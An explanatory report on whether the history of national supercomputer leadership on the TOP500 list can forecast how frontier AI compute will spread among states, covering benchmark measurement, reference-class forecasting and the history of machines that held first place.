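# National supercomputer leadership as a guide to state-backed frontier AI compute

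## What would it mean to forecast AI compute from the history of supercomputers?

A supercomputer is one of the fastest computers of its time, with thousands of processors joined by a fast network so that they can work on one problem together. Governments have owned many of the leading machines, and use them to forecast the weather, model molecules and maintain nuclear weapons. Since June 1993 a public list, the TOP500, has ranked the 500 fastest computers whose owners submit a result. The United States, Japan and China have each held first place, and several other countries have kept machines not far behind. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that the Chinese machine LineShine led the November 2026 list, its second first-place ranking in a row, ahead of three machines in the United States and one in Germany.

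The most capable AI models also need enormous computers, though private companies own most of them. An organisation without access to such a computer cannot train a model at the largest scale, so the spread of these machines among states affects how many independent developers of advanced AI there can be. The history of supercomputers is one of the few long records from which to guess how widely AI computers will spread.

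### FLOP/s, precision and the machines that train AI

Supercomputer speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations a machine completes each second on floating-point numbers, which are the computer's version of scientific notation. A petaflop/s is 10^15 operations per second and an exaflop/s is 10^18. LineShine sustained 2.198 exaflop/s on High Performance Linpack (HPL), the linear-equation test that the TOP500 uses to rank machines. IT-Online reported in *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026) that LineShine has almost 13.8 million cores, the units inside a processor that carry out instructions, and draws about 42 megawatts.

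Precision is the number of bits that the computer uses to store each number. Sixty-four bits hold roughly sixteen significant decimal digits; a common 16-bit format holds about three. A simulation of the atmosphere repeats its sums over a great many small steps, and rounding errors can pile up along the way, so scientists have long relied on 64 bits. Training an AI model means nudging billions of numerical settings, over and over, until the model makes fewer errors on its examples, and that process tolerates much coarser numbers. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon (2026), in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, put the useful range for machine learning at 32, 16, 8 and even 4 bits. (Jack Dongarra is one of the founders of the TOP500.)

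The difference matters because chip designers now favour lower-precision arithmetic. Dongarra and his co-authors list speeds for three generations of processors from Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips. The H200 performs up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, or 989 trillion 16-bit operations. Vera Rubin, the 2026 generation, performs up to 33 trillion and 4,000 trillion respectively. The 64-bit speed has halved, and the 16-bit speed has gone from about 15 times the 64-bit speed to about 120 times.

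A machine's rank can change with the precision of the test. LineShine ranked fourth on HPL-MxP, a version of the benchmark that permits lower precision, with 7.92 exaflop/s. That was only 3.6 times its HPL result, a small gain that IT-Online attributes to the machine's lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators. In *AI Supercomputers*, the research group Epoch AI measures AI machines by multiplying the number of chips by the rated speed of each, rather than using Linpack scores.

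AI supercomputers and traditional supercomputers look alike from the outside, despite the difference in arithmetic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computation used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. No single chip could train such a model in a useful time, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips. The chips must keep exchanging results, so they usually stand close together on one network. The paper defines an AI supercomputer as a system on one campus with chips suited to AI training and at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its day.

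Summit, which the US government launched at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2018, was for a time the world's fastest supercomputer. In 2019 it was also the leading AI supercomputer in Pilz and colleagues' data, with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer was Colossus, owned by the company xAI, with 200,000 chips and more than fifty times Summit's performance.

### The inference

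The argument from supercomputers to AI runs roughly as follows:

1. Several states kept machines near the front of supercomputing for decades.
2. Frontier AI also depends on very large computers.
3. Therefore several states will hold frontier AI compute, and some of them may develop frontier models.

A system can reasonably be counted as "near the front" if it has at least a tenth of the leader's performance. Switzerland's Alps, at 435 petaflop/s on HPL, qualifies with about a fifth of LineShine's speed.

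The conclusion does not follow without a further premise, that whatever kept several states near the front with scientific machines will also operate with AI machines. One possible explanation is that the best processors were for sale. Dongarra and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this carries over to AI. Anyone could buy the hardware when the modern microprocessor rose, but the companies that run the largest data centres now design much of the most advanced AI hardware for themselves. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all have their own chips, and often only internal teams or a few commercial partners can use the newest ones. Other possible explanations are that a science ministry could afford a leading machine and that it had a public use for one. Each of these conditions could fail for AI while both numbered premises remain true.

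Few authors seem to have argued in print that the history of supercomputers can be used to forecast state-backed AI compute. Dongarra and his co-authors come closest, observing that governments' national strategies increasingly treat AI clouds and scientific supercomputers as one strategic resource. If governments do think that way, they have a reason to want AI machines, as they did with supercomputers. But most of the paper is about how different the two have become. The largest AI installations are far larger than the fastest machines on the TOP500, the gap widens every year, and scientific computing has become a niche that depends on hardware designed for other markets.

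*The role of state supercomputers*, in the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, describes how the histories of state supercomputers and AI compute overlap. It says that advanced nations raced in the 2010s to build computers that could handle AI research as well as weather and molecular modelling. The technology giants then outgrew those computers, which now serve smaller players in AI. Pilz and colleagues find that Britain, Germany and Japan, all established supercomputing powers, play only a marginal role in AI supercomputers.

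These authors mention supercomputers mainly to draw a contrast, and none of them predicts that AI compute will spread among states because supercomputers did. Their evidence also does not settle whether it will. Pilz and colleagues' data end in early 2025 and cover perhaps 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and their paper warns that national shares may change dramatically.

### Forecasting from a reference class

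An established method for predicting a new case is to look at what happened in similar past cases. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that shows how this works. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. He replied that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

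The guesses of 18 to 30 months came from looking at the plan in hand and imagining how it would unfold, which Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo called an inside view in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). The expert's answer came from the outside view, which ignores the plan and looks at how similar cases, called the reference class, turned out. In an account that McKinsey Quarterly published, Kahneman called the accuracy of the outside forecast a fluke, and claimed only that a properly chosen reference class shows "where the ballpark is".

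The method itself is older than the name. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set out a procedure for combining the two kinds of knowledge. The forecaster picks a class, estimates its average outcome, makes an intuitive estimate for the case in hand, and judges how well such intuitions usually predict. The last judgement is a number, ρ, between 0 (worthless) and 1 (perfect). Then

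corrected forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average).

Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a novel. Books of its kind sell 4,000 copies on average, and an editor expects this one to sell 12,000. The editor believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which they convert to a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies.

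Invented figures can show how the same calculation would work for AI compute. Suppose six countries typically have a supercomputer near the front, and a close look at today's AI industry suggests that the figure for AI is two. The corrected forecast is four countries if ρ is 0.5 and 2.4 if ρ is 0.9. The result depends heavily on how much one trusts the close look, and nobody has a record of past forecasts of this kind from which to calculate ρ. Kahneman and Tversky also noted that no one had yet evaluated the procedure systematically.

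Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a planning tool. The planner finds a class of similar past projects, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. In 2004 the British government adopted the method for large transport schemes. It suits them because many railways and roads have been built and their costs recorded. Rail projects, for instance, had exceeded their cost forecasts by an average of 44.7%. AI forecasts are subject to two limits that Flyvbjerg acknowledges: choosing a class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and a method based on precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes.

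### One case, many classes

Flyvbjerg wants a reference class broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. These demands conflict, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which he wrote with colleagues, says that finding the right class "involves both art and science". Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the same event can be classified in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Critics usually raise this problem against frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some class of events. Hájek argues that the main rival accounts of probability face versions of it too, so a forecaster cannot escape it by adopting a different account.

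The largest AI computers belong to several classes at once. They are big machines of national importance, like the leaders of the TOP500, which suggests that several states will have them. They are also commercial data centres, and the precedent of cloud computing, which a few American companies dominate, suggests that the machines will stay concentrated. Another option is to forecast each country's share separately. To predict England's share of a future market in transport systems, Kahneman and Tversky suggested looking at its share across other advanced technologies. Applied to AI, that method would give Japan or Germany a respectable share and most other countries very little.

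*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that the reference class problem eases when someone makes predictions about a great many individuals at once, but that purely statistical tools cannot solve it for a single one. The future distribution of AI compute is a single case, so statistics offers limited help here.

As a rough check, a forecaster should treat past cases as only an analogy if the new case differs from them more than they differ from one another. The five machines that exceed one exaflop/s on HPL use quite different processors, but all are in public research centres and do 64-bit science. Colossus belongs to a company and exists to train and run AI models. By this check, the supercomputer record is only an analogy for AI compute, and deserves less weight than a civil engineer would give to the costs of past railways when estimating the cost of a new one.

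### Hosting, owning, making and training

A forecaster must also decide what counts as "holding frontier AI compute." It could mean that a country hosts a machine, that its government or one of its companies owns it, that its industry can make the chips, or that a developer based there trains a frontier model on it. A country often meets some of these definitions but not others.

The ten fastest machines in IT-Online's account of the June 2026 list stand in six countries, but the companies behind their main processors come from three: the United States, China and Japan. Germany hosts JUPITER, which the Jülich research centre operates under EuroHPC, a joint European undertaking. Its processors come from Nvidia, an American company. The Italian energy company Eni owns the sixth-fastest machine, which uses processors from AMD, also American. LineShine has a custom Chinese processor and a Chinese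 network.

Ownership matters because the owner ordinarily decides who may use the machine. Pilz and colleagues point out that users may be in a different country from the machine, since customers can reach many of these systems remotely through cloud services. A government could have a very large AI computer on its soil while foreign firms use most of the computer's capacity, and a developer could train a frontier model on machines rented abroad.

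Training is the furthest removed from the supercomputer record. It takes researchers, data and software as well as chips, and the owner must commit the machine to it for a long time. Pilz and colleagues note that the very large systems of 2017 and 2018 mainly served scientific research and did not carry out large training runs. The TOP500 is good evidence of where machines are and fair evidence of who owns them and whose chips they use, but it provides almost no evidence of whether a state with a fast computer goes on to produce a leading AI model.

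### How many cases are there?

The 68 editions of the TOP500 published through November 2026 provide fewer than 68 independent observations, because a leading machine often stays in front for several lists. Between June and November 2026, none of the ten fastest machines changed position, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. New leaders also depend partly on earlier ones. The three American exascale machines share a manufacturer, a basic platform and a network design, and a rival's success can give a government a reason to fund the next machine. The record is therefore a single ranking that three countries have led, and it might have had only two leading countries if Japan had spent its money elsewhere in the 1990s.

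Small, consistent records are likely to mislead because, as Kahneman and Tversky found, people draw more confidence from a little consistent data than from a larger, less consistent body of data. Their formula for the width of a forecast's range is c × √(1 − ρ²), where c is the width of the range of outcomes in the class of similar cases and ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. If ρ is 0.4, knowledge of the particular case narrows the range by only 8%. For supercomputers, even c is a guess, because there has been only one such competition between states.

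AI has also begun to change the historical record that the forecast would use. Only 27 new systems entered the list in November 2026, the fewest since the list began. Tom's Hardware attributes the shortfall to AI data centres, which now take most of the new hardware.

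## What does the TOP500 ranking measure, and what does it miss?

A machine's place on the TOP500 depends on how fast it solves one kind of mathematical problem, and on whether its owner submits the result. Some fast machines do badly on that problem, and many never appear on the list.

### The Linpack test

HPL requires a computer to find the values of n unknowns that satisfy n linear equations at once. With two unknowns, this is school algebra. If 2x + y = 7 and 4x + 5y = 23, subtracting twice the first equation from the second removes x and leaves 3y = 9, so y is 3 and x is 2. The computer uses the same method, called elimination, on millions of equations. The system is dense, meaning that practically every unknown appears in every equation, so there are almost no missing terms for the program to skip.

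To remove the first unknown, the program adjusts about n² numbers with one multiplication and one subtraction each, which takes about 2n² operations. Removing the next takes about 2(n − 1)², and so on, for a total of roughly (2/3)n³. The program then finds the unknowns one by one, which adds only about 2n² operations. The score is the total number of operations divided by the running time.

Dongarra used this formula in 1977 to calculate the speeds of university mainframes by hand, according to MathWorks' *The LINPACK Benchmark*. The problem then had 100 equations, and almost half of the machines took a second or more to solve it. A machine that took one second was performing about 0.69 million operations a second.

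Owners may now choose n and tune the software to suit their machine, but they cannot change the method. According to TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark*, they must use 64-bit arithmetic and elimination with partial pivoting, which reorders the equations as it goes to keep rounding errors small. The rules exclude Strassen's method, which multiplies large blocks of numbers in fewer operations. The score assumes about (2/3)n³ operations, so a machine using Strassen's method would get credit for operations it had not performed.

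For LineShine, the current leader, Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, gives n = 37,647,359. The cube of n is about 5.336 × 10^22, and two-thirds of that is 3.557 × 10^22 operations. The run took 16,181 seconds, or about four and a half hours, so

3.557 × 10^22 ÷ 16,181 ≈ 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

The 2n² term changes this by less than one part in ten million.

The run used such a large n to keep the processors busy. The data grow with the square of n and the arithmetic with the cube, so a bigger problem gives the processors more to do for each number they fetch. LineShine's table of coefficients held n² numbers, which at eight bytes each took up about 11.3 petabytes of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory. The processors performed an average of about 25 million operations for every number in the table, so they spent little of their time waiting for data, which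 is true of few scientific programs.

### Measured speed and peak speed

The TOP500 publishes two speeds for each machine. Rmax is the measured HPL score and decides the ranking. Rpeak is the theoretical peak, the speed the processors would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle. *Theoretical Peak Performance*, a slide by Dongarra on Netlib, defines it as the speed that the vendor is "guaranteed never to exceed".

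TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists a higher peak speed for El Capitan, the American machine in second place, than for LineShine (2.821 exaflop/s against 2.736). LineShine ranks first because it reached 80% of its peak on HPL, while El Capitan reached 64%. Aurora, another American exascale machine, reached 51%.

Software accounts for some of the difference between a machine's theoretical peak speed and its TOP500 score. Scott Atchley, chief technology officer of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gave an example in ITPro's *Is the Top500 meaningless?*. Shortly before the deadline for the June 2022 list, the laboratory's new machine, Frontier, was running at about half an exaflop/s, and nobody could work out why. Changing one line of software raised its speed to just under one exaflop/s, and a later overnight run passed one. Without that change, the list would have shown the same chips running about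 half as fast.

AI computers rarely have a measured performance score. Epoch AI estimates their performance by multiplying chip counts by rated speeds. The result is close to Rpeak, so it will be higher than an HPL score even at the same precision.

### Two companion tests

HPL suits most machines well, and the TOP500 publishes two other tests that place different demands on them. One of them, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), solves sparse equations, in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. These are common in simulation. In a model of the atmosphere, for instance, each parcel of air directly affects only its neighbours. The program starts from a guess and improves it in repeated passes. Each pass reads the whole problem from memory but does very little arithmetic on each number, so the speed depends mostly on how quickly the memory and network deliver data.

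Supercomputers score far lower on HPCG than on HPL. LineShine leads on HPCG with 22.0 petaflop/s, 1% of its HPL score. Fugaku, a Japanese machine that ranks ninth on HPL, comes third in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) with 16.0 petaflop/s. It ranks ahead of Frontier, although Frontier's HPL score is three times as high.

HPL-MxP uses dense equations, as HPL does, but allows mixed precision. The program does most of the elimination with low-precision numbers, usually 16-bit, to get a rough answer. It then repeatedly calculates the error at higher precision and corrects the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. Machines with special circuits for low-precision arithmetic benefit greatly. The scores below, all in exaflop/s except for HPCG, come from the June 2026 table and from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

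| Machine | HPL (Rmax) | Peak (Rpeak) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 2.736 | 22.00 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 | 2.821 | 17.41 | 16.7 |
| Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 2.056 | 14.05 | 11.4 |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 1.980 | 5.61 | 11.6 |

On HPL-MxP, El Capitan is more than twice as fast as LineShine, which drops to fourth. Dongarra's report puts LineShine's theoretical 16-bit peak at about 11 exaflop/s, so even a run at that peak would have finished behind Frontier. Dongarra told Tom's Hardware (*The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*) that the results "describe different capabilities, not a contradiction".

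Neither of the two 64-bit tests is clearly the better guide to scientific work. One program on LineShine simulated a brain of 86 billion neurons at 24.4 petaflop/s, much nearer to the machine's HPCG score than to its HPL score. But Atchley says that real scientific jobs on Frontier have exceeded an exaflop/s. Scientific programs evidently vary considerably in how much arithmetic they do for each number they fetch.

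For AI, HPL-MxP is the most relevant of the three because it rewards low-precision arithmetic. But it is a short equation-solving test, so a high score is weak evidence that a machine could train a model for weeks without trouble. The choice of test can still decide whether a machine counts as near the frontier. CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, scores 135.4 petaflop/s on HPL, about 6% of LineShine's result and short of the one-tenth mark. Its HPL-MxP score is 24.4 times as high, at about 3.3 exaflop/s, or a fifth of El Capitan's.

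Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge, is much faster at 8-bit arithmetic than at the 64-bit arithmetic that the TOP500 measures. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* gives its capacity as 20 exaflop/s at 8 bits and 317 petaflop/s at 64 bits, a ratio of about 63. The US government bought Lux largely for AI, but its 8-bit speed did not count towards its rank when it entered the November 2026 list in 14th place.

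### The machines that are not on the list

TOP500's account of its tables describes the list as covering the most powerful commercially available systems "known to us". Submitting a result is voluntary.

Companies that train AI models have little reason to run HPL, the benchmark the TOP500 uses to rank machines. Julian Kunkel, a professor of high-performance computing at Göttingen, told Tom's Hardware that "there is no sense for any private AI system to run HPL". The company would have to take thousands of expensive chips away from paying work and spend days tuning them to produce a number its customers do not use. Some firms also want competitors to know as little as possible about their machines. MLPerf, a set of tests that includes real AI training tasks, would be more informative than HPL, but it is also voluntary, and a poor result could embarrass a laboratory.

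A few companies submit anyway. Microsoft's Eagle, which uses Nvidia's H100 chips, holds seventh place with 561 petaflop/s, and SoftBank submitted CHIE-4. These entries show that commercial AI hardware can run HPL well. Owners chose not to submit most of the missing systems.

Some public machines are also absent. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* lists the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois and China's national laboratories among those that do not submit. China kept its fastest machines off the list for several years, and Dongarra has said that Chinese researchers told him they were not permitted to enter them. LineShine's designers felt free to submit it because they had built it without public funding, according to a New York Times report cited in Engadget's *China takes back top spot in latest supercomputer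 ranking*. If that is the reason, the Chinese machines most likely to be missing are the state-funded ones, which are the cases a forecast of state-backed compute needs.

These omissions distort the ranking in different ways. The missing company machines are largely American, so leaving them out makes computing look more evenly spread among countries than it is. TOP500's organisers cite an estimate that five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. China, meanwhile, looks weaker than it is, at least in scientific computing, because the list leaves out Chinese state machines. No simple correction fixes both problems, since the sizes of the missing machines are mostly unknown.

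Missing submissions distort counts of listed systems even more. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* reports 163 American systems and 18 Chinese ones in November 2026, which put China seventh by number but first by speed. The list doesn't show how much of the difference in counts is due to China having fewer machines and how much to it submitting fewer.

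### Why were there so few new systems in November 2026?

The November list had 27 new systems, or 5.4% of the total, which TOP500 (2026) called the lowest figure ever "by a wide margin". The list a year earlier had 45, and The Next Platform called it the weakest since the publication began tracking new entries in June 2024.

One explanation is that AI companies are buying up the parts. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* reports that memory and other components have become hard to get because the largest cloud companies dominate the market. Another possible explanation is that many centres already have the machines they planned to buy and are waiting for better ones. The organisers describe a "mature phase in the current deployment cycle" and say that the next change at the top must wait for the next generation of large systems.

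Many new machines are missing from the list because their owners do not submit them. This does not by itself explain a sudden fall, because AI companies seldom submitted machines before either. It could help explain the fall only if those companies are taking hardware that universities and laboratories would otherwise have bought and listed, which would again be an effect of the shortage.

The new entries fit either account. The largest, South Korea's HANGANG, reached 342.6 petaflop/s and 12th place with the same type of Nvidia chip as Alps, an older Swiss machine. Centres might be installing that chip because newer ones are not ready, or because AI companies get the newer ones first. Lux provides slightly clearer evidence. It has more than 4,000 recent AMD accelerators, and it reached the list a little over a year after the US Department of Energy and AMD announced a $1 billion deal for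 two machines. A government with that much money can evidently still get chips, but a university with a small budget may not be able to, and smaller centres account for most of the list's turnover.

The rest of the list did keep growing. Tom's Hardware reports that combined performance rose 4.4% in six months to 19.57 exaflop/s, and that the score needed for 500th place rose 7.3%. The second figure is weaker evidence of health than it seems, because new machines push out the slowest ones, which raises the threshold under almost any conditions. Future lists should help separate the explanations. If the number of new entries recovers once the next chips arrive, timing was probably the main cause. If it stays low while AI companies keep buying, the shortage is the better explanation, and the TOP500 will be a poorer guide to new computers than in the 2010s.

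### What first place shows about a country

LineShine's first place is good evidence that an organisation in China could assemble a machine of that size and keep its processors working on one calculation for four and a half hours. LineShine uses Chinese processors and a Chinese network, but the ranking does not require domestic hardware, so a country could lead the list with imported chips.

First place is much weaker evidence of a country's total computing power. The three American exascale machines together score 4.17 exaflop/s on HPL, nearly twice LineShine's result, but the TOP500 ranks each machine separately. First place also doesn't establish that a country leads in AI. Experts whom Reuters consulted for *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought the result might reveal more about Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than about its position in the AI race.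 LineShine's fourth place on HPL-MxP supports their view, although that test also covers only machines whose owners entered them.

The ranking also depends on operators choosing to submit their results. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* reports that Addison Snell, who heads the research firm Intersect360, told Reuters he was surprised by LineShine's submission but not by its speed. If the Shenzhen centre had not submitted its result, El Capitan would still be first on the list, even though China and the United States would have the same computers they have now.

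## How did first place pass between the United States, Japan and China?

The United States has led 38 of the 68 lists, Japan 17 and China 13, and first place has moved from one country to another 14 times. These totals come from counting the leader on each list. The runs shown on TOP500's page on past leaders overlap by one list, because the page extends the run of Japan's Fugaku to June 2022, when the American machine Frontier already led.

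The table below lists 23 reigns by 22 machines, because Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel led twice. "Jump" is the new leader's first score divided by the previous leader's last score while in first place. "Processors" gives the home country of the company or research institute that designed the machine's main processors. Most of the scores come from the TOP500's profiles. *Fastest supercomputer by year*, an unofficial table, supplies the later scores of several machines that grew while they led. Giga- means 10^9 and tera- means 10^12.

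| First led | Machine | Country | Builder | Processors | Lists led | First leading score (FLOP/s) | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 1993 | CM-5 | US | Thinking Machines | US | 1 | 59.7 giga | – |
| Nov 1993 | Numerical Wind Tunnel | Japan | Fujitsu | Japan | 1 | 124 giga | 2.1 |
| Jun 1994 | Paragon XP/S 140 | US | Intel | US | 1 | 143.4 giga | 1.2 |
| Nov 1994 | Numerical Wind Tunnel (enlarged) | Japan | Fujitsu | Japan | 3 | 170 giga | 1.2 |
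| Jun 1996 | SR2201 | Japan | Hitachi | Japan | 1 | 232.4 giga | 1.4 |
| Nov 1996 | CP-PACS | Japan | Hitachi, University of Tsukuba | Japan | 1 | 368.2 giga | 1.6 |
| Jun 1997 | ASCI Red | US | Intel | US | 7 | 1.068 tera | 2.9 |
| Nov 2000 | ASCI White | US | IBM | US | 3 | 4.94 tera | 2.1 |
| Jun 2002 | Earth Simulator | Japan | NEC | Japan | 5 | 35.86 tera | 5.0 |
| Nov 2004 | BlueGene/L | US | IBM | US | 7 | 70.72 tera | 2.0 |
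| Jun 2008 | Roadrunner | US | IBM | US | 3 | 1.026 peta | 2.1 |
| Nov 2009 | Jaguar | US | Cray | US | 2 | 1.759 peta | 1.6 |
| Nov 2010 | Tianhe-1A | China | National University of Defense Technology | US | 1 | 2.57 peta | 1.5 |
| Jun 2011 | K computer | Japan | Fujitsu | Japan | 2 | 8.16 peta | 3.2 |
| Jun 2012 | Sequoia | US | IBM | US | 1 | 16.32 peta | 1.6 |
| Nov 2012 | Titan | US | Cray | US | 1 | 17.59 peta | 1.1 |
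| Jun 2013 | Tianhe-2 | China | National University of Defense Technology | US | 6 | 33.86 peta | 1.9 |
| Jun 2016 | Sunway TaihuLight | China | National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering & Technology | China | 4 | 93.01 peta | 2.7 |
| Jun 2018 | Summit | US | IBM | US | 4 | 122.3 peta | 1.3 |
| Jun 2020 | Fugaku | Japan | Fujitsu | Japan | 4 | 415.5 peta | 2.8 |
| Jun 2022 | Frontier | US | HPE | US | 5 | 1.102 exa | 2.5 |
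| Nov 2024 | El Capitan | US | HPE | US | 3 | 1.742 exa | 1.4 |
| Jun 2026 | LineShine | China | Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center | China | 2 so far | 2.198 exa | 1.2 |

China's record looks weaker if one counts by the processor's country of origin. Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which account for seven of its 13 lists, ran on American chips. Machines with American processors have led 45 lists, those with Japanese processors 17, and those with Chinese processors six. These labels simplify a little. For example, Hitachi's chips followed a Hewlett-Packard design, and Fugaku's use an instruction set from the British company Arm.

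### Vector processors against thousands of simpler ones

In the first years of the list, two supercomputer designs competed. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, which suits simulations that repeat the same calculation at many points in the air or in a jet engine. A massively parallel machine splits the problem among hundreds or thousands of simpler processors that work at the same time and exchange results. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Vector Supercomputers from Japan* (1997), vector machines generally needed custom chips, while parallel machines could often use off-the-shelf chips but lost time passing messages.

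The first leader, the CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ran 1,024 processors in parallel. Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory, a government institute, worked with Fujitsu to develop the Numerical Wind Tunnel, which ran 140 vector processors in parallel. TOP500 (1993) lists it at 124 gigaflop/s, against 59.7 for the CM-5, so each of its processors was about 15 times as fast on the test as one of the CM-5's.

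Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, took the lead back with an Intel Paragon of 3,680 processors. Intel's operating system ran poorly on so many processors, so Sandia's engineers adapted a much simpler one of their own. The margin was small, at 143.4 gigaflop/s against 124.0 for the Japanese machine (TOP500, 1994). The Japanese laboratory recovered first place in November by enlarging its machine to 167 processors. Its score rose by 37% with only 19% more processors, so tuning probably supplied part of the gain. With the same 167 processors, the machine later reached 229 gigaflop/s, a further 35% increase (TOP500, 1997).

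Two parallel machines from Hitachi followed. The SR2201 at the University of Tokyo was a commercial product that Hitachi had introduced only three months earlier. CP-PACS, at the University of Tsukuba, was a non-commercial extension of the SR2201 with twice as many processors, intended for physics research. Planning for CP-PACS began in summer 1991, the education ministry approved it in spring 1992, and it reached first place in November 1996. A government that wants the fastest machine evidently has to commit years before knowing what the competition will be.

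The United States returned to the top in June 1997 with ASCI Red, the first machine to exceed one teraflop/s. The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), a Department of Energy programme for defence simulations, funded it, and TOP500 credits the programme with opening "a completely new source of funds." Intel built the machine from thousands of the same kind of processor it sold for ordinary computers. ASCI Red started out 2.9 times as fast as CP-PACS, later reached 2.379 teraflop/s through upgrades, and led seven lists.

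### The anti-dumping case against NEC

While the United States and Japan competed for first place, they also argued over supercomputer sales. In 1996 the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, a longtime customer of the American company Cray Research, chose vector machines from the Japanese company NEC. *Commerce Revokes Antidumping Order on Japanese Supercomputers* (La Rocque and Odessey, 2001) describes the proposed deal as four supercomputers over five years. The centre received federal money through the National Science Foundation. No Japanese company had beaten Cray in a major federal procurement before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Supercomputer Maker Wins Anti-Dumping Ruling* (1997).

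On 29 July 1996, Cray filed a complaint accusing NEC of dumping, or selling abroad at an unfairly low price. Cray claimed that NEC would lose $65 million on the sale. Under US law, the Commerce Department decides whether the price is unfair, and the International Trade Commission decides whether the imports harm an American industry or threaten to. The department's final decision, published in the Federal Register (1997), set duties of 454% for NEC and 173% for Fujitsu, so a buyer of a $10 million NEC machine would have owed about another $45 million.

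The commission then had to decide which industry to protect. NEC and Fujitsu wanted it to consider all supercomputers together, since parallel machines competed for many of the same customers. The commission considered only vector machines, of which Cray was the sole American maker. It reasoned that some programs ran much better on vector machines and that moving a program to another kind of machine could take a lot of work. Tech Monitor's *Cray wins anti-dumping case in US* reports that NEC complained of an "artificial definition" of the industry.

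Even with the narrower definition, the commission found that the imports only threatened injury and had not yet caused it. It attributed the existing difficulties to falling government spending on vector machines, competition from parallel machines and Cray's own restructuring. In 1998 the Court of International Trade sent the finding back and asked for a better explanation of how the imports threatened harm. Pogue (1999), in *NEC Corp. v. United States*, accepted the commission's revised explanation. The judge noted its argument that the market was so small, and each machine so expensive, that losing even one sale mattered.

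The Cato Institute, which favours free trade, argued that such high duties effectively shut Japanese supercomputers out of the country. The duties helped Cray less than might be expected. The research centre had already cancelled the NEC order after the National Science Foundation decided not to contribute. Its computing director told the Los Angeles Times that he would buy a highly parallel machine instead of Cray's vector model. In May 2001 the Commerce Department revoked the duties at Cray's request, after Cray had agreed earlier that year to sell NEC's vector machines in North America.

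The case shows how far the United States would go to protect a domestic supplier, but it had little effect on who led the TOP500. ASCI Red had taken first place three months before the commission ruled, and the commission excluded machines of its class. NEC built the next Japanese leader for a customer in Japan, where the duties did not apply.

### The Earth Simulator and the American response

That machine was the Earth Simulator, which entered the list in June 2002 at 35.86 teraflop/s. It was almost five times as fast as ASCI White, the IBM machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that had led the previous three lists. No other handover has come close to that ratio. Japan's government agencies for space, atomic energy and marine science had started the project in 1997 to simulate the climate and the Earth's interior. NEC supplied 5,120 vector processors, each about eight times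 as fast on HPL as one of ASCI White's 8,192 processors, which came from IBM's commercial range.

The result alarmed American computer scientists, and Dongarra called the machine a "Computenik," after Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that had surprised the United States in 1957. In 2004 Congress passed the Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act, which authorised new leading machines for civilian science, and the department chose Oak Ridge National Laboratory as a site. But the United States had not fallen behind overall, since seven of the ten fastest machines on the November 2002 list were American and only one was Japanese.

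The response also had little to do with how the United States regained first place. BlueGene/L, which overtook the Earth Simulator in November 2004, was a project that IBM and Livermore had agreed on in November 2001, before the Japanese machine appeared on the list. IBM took nearly the opposite approach to NEC, getting its speed from tens of thousands of slow, low-power processors. The first winning score, 70.72 teraflop/s, came from a partial machine still at IBM's Rochester site. IBM doubled the system by June 2005 and again by that November, and by November 2007 it had reached 478.2 teraflop/s, nearly seven times its first score.

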